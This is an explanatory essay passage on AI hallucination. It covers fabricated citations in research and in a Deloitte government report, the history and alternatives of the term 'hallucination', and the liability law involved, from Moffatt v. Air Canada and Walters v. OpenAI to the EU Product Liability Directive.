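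A falsehood can also go unnoticed because nobody checks it. Scientific references are easier to look up than most claims, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million of them in 2.5 million papers. Non-existent references rose sharply after researchers began using language models widely. The study conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated citations, and that journals and moderators of preprints (papers posted before review) caught only a fraction of them.

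### How long falsehoods last among people

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind the rules under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Emails released by DEWR show that on 22 August, seven weeks later, officials asked Deloitte to respond urgently to a journalist's questions about the report. The journalist had heard from a welfare academic. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media (Fortune, 2025).

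The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney with the right journal and issue but the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte used it to support a point about software design, though the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A library catalogue search would have shown within minutes that the two books did not exist. The misuse of Carney's article was harder to detect because the checker had to know the article or read it. Fortune also describes an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

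Deloitte told the government that staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The AI tools gave no warning that the references they produced were false, and Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

DEWR demanded the return of the last payment, A$97,587.11. According to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens political party, this was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, and the Finance Department learned of the errors from the media.

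The report was corrected more than once after the first errors were found. Deloitte carried out a review under its chief risk officer and supplied a new version on 26 September 2025, which DEWR described as having "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The current notice on DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists a further update on 3 February 2026 but doesn't describe the later corrections, so they may have had nothing to do with AI. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Western Australia also asked Deloitte for money back, over a university report with fake references and wrong sums.

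Courts are better placed to catch invented sources because the opposing side has a reason to look them up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of court cases in April 2025. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and it leaves out cases where this was only alleged. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November, the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

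The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The count for the fourth quarter was 117 by late November, with more than five weeks left, and cases can take time to reach the database. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered. However, the database can't show how many invented citations got past both the judge and the other side.

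## Why a separate term was proposed, and which one

Charlotin's database lists false citations under "hallucination", but computer scientists first used the word for something they wanted their programs to do. In computer vision, a program hallucinated when it added plausible detail to an image that was too coarse to contain it. Von Csefalvay's *Just noise in the neurons* traces the term to Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), although Eric Mjolsness had already used it in his 1986 doctoral thesis.

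Baker and Kanade's program learned from clear photographs what faces usually look like, and used that knowledge to enlarge a small, blurry picture of a face. A scar too faint to show in the small picture would be missing from the large one, but the user would still get the sharper face they had asked for.

Researchers in machine translation gave "hallucination" its negative sense in the 2000s, when they used it for a type of failure. In 2015, Karpathy wrote that a small language model had hallucinated a link to a web page that didn't exist. By 2017, researchers at Google were using the word for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Meta warned users about hallucinations when it released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, defining them as "confident statements that are not true". It gave a similar warning with its science model Galactica in November 2022, two weeks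 before ChatGPT appeared.

Meta's warning shows that the chatbot sense of "hallucinate" was in use by 2021. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, mentions a claim that a New York Times reporter introduced this sense in February 2023, which is too late. Newspapers certainly helped the word spread, though, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense later in 2023.

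The face program and the chatbot both fill gaps in their input with material typical of their training data. The main difference is whether the user wanted the gaps filled. The definition also became looser as the word spread. Early research on generated text mostly used "hallucination" for output that was unfaithful to a given source. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the share of papers that define the term at all has fallen steadily since 2021.

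### What "bug", "crash" and "error" leave out

The practical case for a separate word is that the older ones mislead people about where to look for the cause. "Bug" suggests a faulty line of code. Looking for one made sense when ChatGPT produced gibberish in February 2024, because OpenAI found the fault and fixed it. But an engineer who looked for the line that caused DeepSeek-V3 to give wrong birthdays would probably find nothing to correct.

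The word "crash" suggests that a system has visibly stopped. A manager who hears that the company's chatbot has crashed will ask when it will be running again. If the chatbot has been inventing refund policies, the manager needs to ask what it has told customers and for how long.

"Error" is accurate, but it doesn't indicate that the output looks sound. It also covers output like "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which nobody needs a warning about. A word that means "wrong, but you can't tell by reading it" gives people a reason to check the content even when the text seems fine.

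Nate Angell, who proposed the term "mirage" with the writing instructor Anna Mills, said on a podcast from information labs that he finds it useful to have different words for outputs that people consider unexpected or incorrect. Otherwise, he said, everything a model produces goes into "one big undifferentiated basket".

These reasons for a separate term hold even if hallucinations are errors. The word "typo" is useful because it helps an editor know what to look for, and using it doesn't imply that typos aren't mistakes. It is therefore much easier to justify a separate word than to show that hallucinations are a separate kind of failure.

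It also doesn't show that the word has to come from psychology. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, ask what people would lose if they stopped using mental metaphors for false chatbot output. They would mainly lose a short way of saying that the output is both fluent and false, so a replacement should keep that meaning. It should also apply even when the model runs correctly, and it shouldn't suggest more of a mind than the evidence supports.

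"Hallucination" doesn't meet these standards very well. In people, hallucinations often come from illness, drugs or lack of sleep, so the word suggests that something in the model has broken down. It also implies perception, and United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* objects that an AI system "is not perceiving reality in the first place" and calls the metaphor lazy and dangerously misleading.

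The metaphor is also wrong about who is fooled. Scientific American uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a floating dagger. Anyone standing next to him would not see it. With a chatbot, the people reading its answer are the ones at risk of being fooled.

### Confabulation

Doctors use "confabulation" for false accounts that a patient gives to fill a gap in memory, without meaning to deceive anyone. It is the alternative to "hallucination" with the most support in medicine. In an exchange of letters that AuntMinnie describes, Thornton argued that confabulations are invented but usually logical statements, and gave non-existent references as an example. Brender replied, agreeing that "hallucination" is stigmatising and should go. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, objects more precisely that "hallucination" places the error in perception.

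The US standards agency NIST adopted "confabulation" in its July 2024 guidance on managing generative AI risks. NIST defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and describes it as a natural result of how generative models work. Under this definition, a model can confabulate even when its software runs correctly. NIST also noted that some people found "hallucination" and "fabrication" too human, though "confabulation" also describes something people do.

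Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, disagreed about what "confabulation" means. One commenter thought it required knowing the right answer and giving a different one. Another replied that it means the opposite by the standard definitions, and quoted the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who call it "honest lying". The term is a risky choice for a public warning because educated readers can take it in two opposite senses.

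The second commenter's best example comes from Michael Gazzaniga's work in the 1970s with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When the right hemisphere started an action, the left hemisphere, which didn't know why, made up a reason that fitted. Language models similarly produce text that makes sense of whatever came before it.

But these patients had unusual brains, and doctors mostly see confabulation after brain damage, so the word is a poor fit for a system that is working normally. The exception is if one accepts the philosopher William Hirstein's broader view that healthy people confabulate whenever they give an answer instead of admitting they don't know.

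"Confabulation" also covers only some hallucinations. It describes a model making up a birthday it never learned, but not the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found on questions the same models could answer correctly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* therefore uses "confabulation" only for errors that come from missing or inaccessible knowledge, and adds "semantic illusion" as a second type. Psychologists illustrate semantic illusions with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.

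The same paper keeps "hallucination" as the name for both types together. It also cites a study in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". "Fabrication" conveys coherence and doesn't imply a breakdown, but it suggests deliberate invention to many people. That is a serious drawback because there is little evidence that models usually intend to deceive when they hallucinate.

### Bullshit and shameless guesses

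In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who care what the truth is because they want to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs".

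"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes hard bullshit, in which the speaker tries to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires no such intention. The paper claims with confidence only that ChatGPT produces at least the soft form. Calling its output bullshit therefore implies less about ChatGPT having a mind than the word suggests.

Pre-training gives some support to calling a model "indifferent" to truth, since the training penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The word is harder to defend for an assistant. Developers train assistants partly for accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that hold back an answer when a name is unfamiliar. A person who usually declined to answer when unsure would seem to care at least a little about getting things right.

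The term "bullshit" conveys well that hallucinations can be coherent. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalls students using the word for essays that combined guesses, vague generalities and loosely related facts to resemble a real answer. Professors often passed them because they were well organised and made some correct points.

Like Karpathy's "dream machines", the term "bullshit" covers correct answers as well as wrong ones. If a model's output is bullshit because of how the model produces it, then "Darwin" is bullshit even when it correctly completes a sentence about *The Origin of Species*. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept this because they want to describe the system and not just its failures, but a tester who has to count wrong answers still needs another word for them.

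Many people who prefer "bullshit" complain that "hallucination" treats a program like a person. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan's reply that "bullshit" does the same. Gunkel and Coghlan don't object to using metaphors, but they think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are better metaphors than "bullshit".

Alexander's term "shameless guesses" conveys the same indifference without the insult. It compares the model to a student who fills in every blank on a test because a wrong answer loses no marks. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace.net networking blog, summarises the argument and adds a commercial motive: a model that often output "I don't know" would be bad for business.

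This fits what Kalai and colleagues found about tests that give no credit for "I don't know", but it fits pre-training less well. As another commenter on Alexander's essay points out, a model in pre-training doesn't pick single answers. Pre-training also heavily penalizes a confident wrong prediction.

A result from Asadi and colleagues also complicates the idea that the model is guessing. They asked GPT-5.1 questions about images without providing the images. In one condition, they asked as if the images were there, and in the other, they told the model that there was no image and that it should guess. Its accuracy was markedly lower when it was told to guess, although the instruction should have made little difference if it had been guessing all along. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the model answer more cautiously. The changed wording might also have lowered the score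 by itself, so this isn't strong evidence about what happens inside the model.

"Shameless guess" describes the wrong birthdays well, but it is too narrow to replace "hallucination". Guesses can be right, and people usually know when they are guessing. A model that repeats a common mistake it learned from thousands of web pages isn't guessing in any ordinary sense.

### Mirage, irregularity and undesirable output

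Mills and Angell propose "mirage" in *Are We Tripping? The Mirage of AI Hallucinations*. They want a word that describes false output as a predictable result of training data and engineering, rather than as a sign of a mind losing touch with reality.

A mirage appears on a hot road when light from the sky bends through warm air near the surface and looks like water. The light, the air and the driver's eyes all behave normally, and a camera would record the same thing. The driver's mistake is to conclude that the road is wet. "Mirage" therefore suits a failure in which the software can run correctly, the output looks convincing and the mistaken belief is the observer's.

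Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" only for answers about input that the model never received. Mills and Angell would also use it for an invented detail in a real X-ray. Readers in 2026 therefore have to find out which definition a writer is using.

Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *‘AI lost the prompt!’*, draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between a mistake and an irregularity. A mistake has a place in an activity. For example, if someone gives the wrong date for a birthday, other people understand what the person was trying to do and how to correct the date. An irregularity violates certainties that people rely on to make sense of each other at all, so they can't understand it even as a mistake.

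By this distinction, "03-07" is a mistake. An older OpenAI model's reply to a question about "TheNitrome" with a sentence about curry was closer to an irregularity. That term concerns what users can understand, so it can apply even when the program ran correctly, and it implies nothing about the model's mind. But it names the incomprehensible output that a definition based on coherence leaves out. Ariso and Bannister don't offer it as a complete replacement, and they set out criteria for a term that would cover both mistakes and irregularities.

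Emily Bender, a linguist, and Nanna Inie, a computer scientist, want to remove all the mental vocabulary. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they quote Drew McDermott's 1976 warning to AI researchers that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be proved. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood anything.

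Bender and Inie later proposed "undesirable output" as a substitute for "hallucination". In June 2026, they also published a guide to discussing AI without such language in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Their phrase implies nothing about whether the software ran normally or has a mind, but it is so broad that it loses the warning that an error may be hard to spot. A rude reply, a blank page and a recipe in the wrong language are all undesirable, and a user can spot each immediately.

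"Undesirable" also depends on what somebody wants. *Why "Hallucination"?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, has the same problem when it describes hallucination as output that doesn't match the user's desires or expectations. A lawyer who needs a precedent may be pleased with an invented one until the other side checks it, and a true answer may be unwelcome.

| Term | Allows for correct execution | Conveys coherence | What it suggests about a mind |
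|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Only loosely | Only loosely | The model perceives things |
| Confabulation | Partly | Yes | The model remembers and believes things |
| Fabrication | Yes | Yes | The model may intend to deceive |
| Bullshit | Yes | Yes | The model doesn't care about truth |
| Shameless guess | Yes | Partly | The model knows that it is guessing |
| Mirage | Yes | Yes | The observer is misled |
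| Irregularity | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Undesirable output | Yes | No | Nothing |

"Mirage" is the best of these on meaning alone, and it would have been a good choice in 2021. But it now has two definitions and few users, while almost everyone who has used a chatbot knows roughly what "hallucination" means. The sensible compromise is probably to keep "hallucination" as the general label, define it, and use narrower terms such as "confabulation" where the cause is known.

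### The case for plain "error"

Some computer scientists think it is a mistake to search for a better term. Mary Shaw, a pioneer of software engineering, calls the fashion for "hallucination" appalling because it treats a program like a person and presents errors as "idiosyncratic quirks of the system even when they're objectively incorrect".

In Northeastern Global News' *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*, Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, says that "the model made an error" is more precise than "hallucination". That is good advice for a company writing to a customer who received a false answer. The customer needs to know that the answer was wrong, and a psychological metaphor could make the error sound excusable.

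"Error" is less useful to the engineer who has to prevent the next failure, because it could mean almost anything. It also would not satisfy everyone who dislikes "hallucination". Bender and Inie also reject saying that AI makes "mistakes", because this too describes a program as if it were a person attempting something.

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check information online, complains that "hallucination" now covers any mistake an AI system makes. If a chatbot confuses two real people with the same name, or misreads a table, people say it hallucinated, so the word means no more than "error" does.

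Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* lists problems that the label "hallucination" hides, including missing source material, unclear prompts, tampering with the training data, and plausible text that nobody verified. These need different remedies. A company can supply a missing document in an afternoon, but finding out whether someone has tampered with a training set could take months.

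A new name alone doesn't solve this. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* argues that NIST's "confabulation" and Microsoft's "hallucinations" each group six different patterns into one category. One is a loss of accuracy as the output gets longer. Another is a partial analysis that the model presents as complete, which might not contain any false sentences.

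Caulfield's complaint is strong evidence that people misuse the word, but it also implies that a narrower use would be worth having. Doctors kept the word "migraine" even though many people use it for any bad headache.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse*, suggest that the looseness persists because terms such as "hallucination", "agent" and "alignment" have both a narrow technical definition and a broader, more human meaning. A developer can defend the word by pointing to the technical definition while the public pictures a machine with a mind. Defining the word whenever it appears reduces this problem, but newspaper headlines rarely have room for a definition.

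### Whether the word shifts blame

Critics also say that "hallucination" excuses developers from responsibility. *Worth Reading* calls the term "a marketing masterstroke", because people often aren't responsible for their hallucinations but are responsible for bullshit and shameless guesses. Bender and Inie similarly argue that any wording that treats a program as an agent draws attention away from those who built the program and those who chose to use it.

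The objection has some force in conversation, because saying "the chatbot hallucinated" instead of "the airline published a false refund policy" leaves out the company. But a claim that a model was running correctly is not a defence in itself. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, insist that generative AI systems are products and not people, and the law has long covered products that work exactly as their makers intended and still hurt someone.

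The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, such as a ladder with a cracked rung in an otherwise sound batch. It has a design defect if the maker left out a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A design defect affects every ladder made to that design, so each one may match the drawings and still tip over too easily.

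The flawed Pentium is like the ladders that tip over. Intel's factories put the same bad table into every chip, so comparing a chip with its design would have found nothing wrong. The calculator with π typed as 3.15 is similar if every copy has the same number. A memory chip that corrupts a language model's weights on one server is more like the ladder with the cracked rung.

A developer who proves that a model executed correctly has rebutted only the claim of a manufacturing defect. Whether the design was defective remains open, as it does for the deliberate development faults in the 2004 dependability taxonomy and the functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448. Proof that the model worked as designed may even help the injured person by ruling out a random hardware fault.

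That person would still have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and the obvious candidate is a model that abstains more often. Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's factual test, so fewer falsehoods are clearly possible. But Fable also gets more questions right, and its developer could argue that users would lose something valuable. A court would have to weigh the reduction in wrong answers against the loss of correct ones, and it might decide differently for a medical assistant than for a quiz game.

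American courts haven't settled how far product liability law applies to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to go ahead if they concerned defects in the app, but not ideas its characters expressed. A hallucination is hard to classify this way because the false sentence is content, but it also results from a design decision to build a system that would guess.

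### Two chatbots in court

The two best-known rulings on false chatbot answers relied on other areas of law. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

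In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one page of the site was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

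The chatbot in this case may not have used a language model, though people often cite the case as one about AI hallucination. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The tribunal didn't need to know whether a model had invented the policy, a programmer had typed it in or someone had forgotten to update it, because the airline was responsible for the information on its website in each case.

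*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) had the opposite outcome. In 2023, a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. When the journalist tried again, it produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

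Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about false output and soon found that the accusation was false, so no reader had reasonably taken it as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it had acted with "actual malice", which in defamation law means knowing a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. Walters also conceded that the summary had caused no financial loss.

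Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm however careful it was. Defamation law required fault, and OpenAI had made considerable efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them.

The results differ mostly because Moffatt believed a company's statement about its own fares and lost money, while the journalist doubted a summary, checked it and published nothing. Neither decision excused a company on the ground that its software was running properly. But *Walters* suggests that precautions and warnings can protect a developer where the law requires fault.

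### The European Union's new rules

Liability under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive doesn't require fault. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

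Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning affects it. Because the test is about safety, a model with no coding fault can fail it. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" could offer less legal protection than it did in Georgia.

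A developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would be difficult to use for hallucination, because Meta was warning its users about it in 2021.

Proof is a bigger obstacle for the injured person. Courts must presume a defect when an "obvious malfunction" causes harm in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. A wrong drug dose in a fluent answer is hardly obvious, so the fluency that makes hallucinations hard to notice may also make this presumption hard to use. Under a separate rule in the directive for technically complex products, if a defect would be excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut that presumption.

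The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation, so neither Moffatt nor Walters could have used it.

It also says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice considered a case about printed advice in 2021, under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the bad advice had nothing to do with the paper as a physical object. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that the answer is information, and the reader could reply that the software that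 produced it is a product under the new directive.
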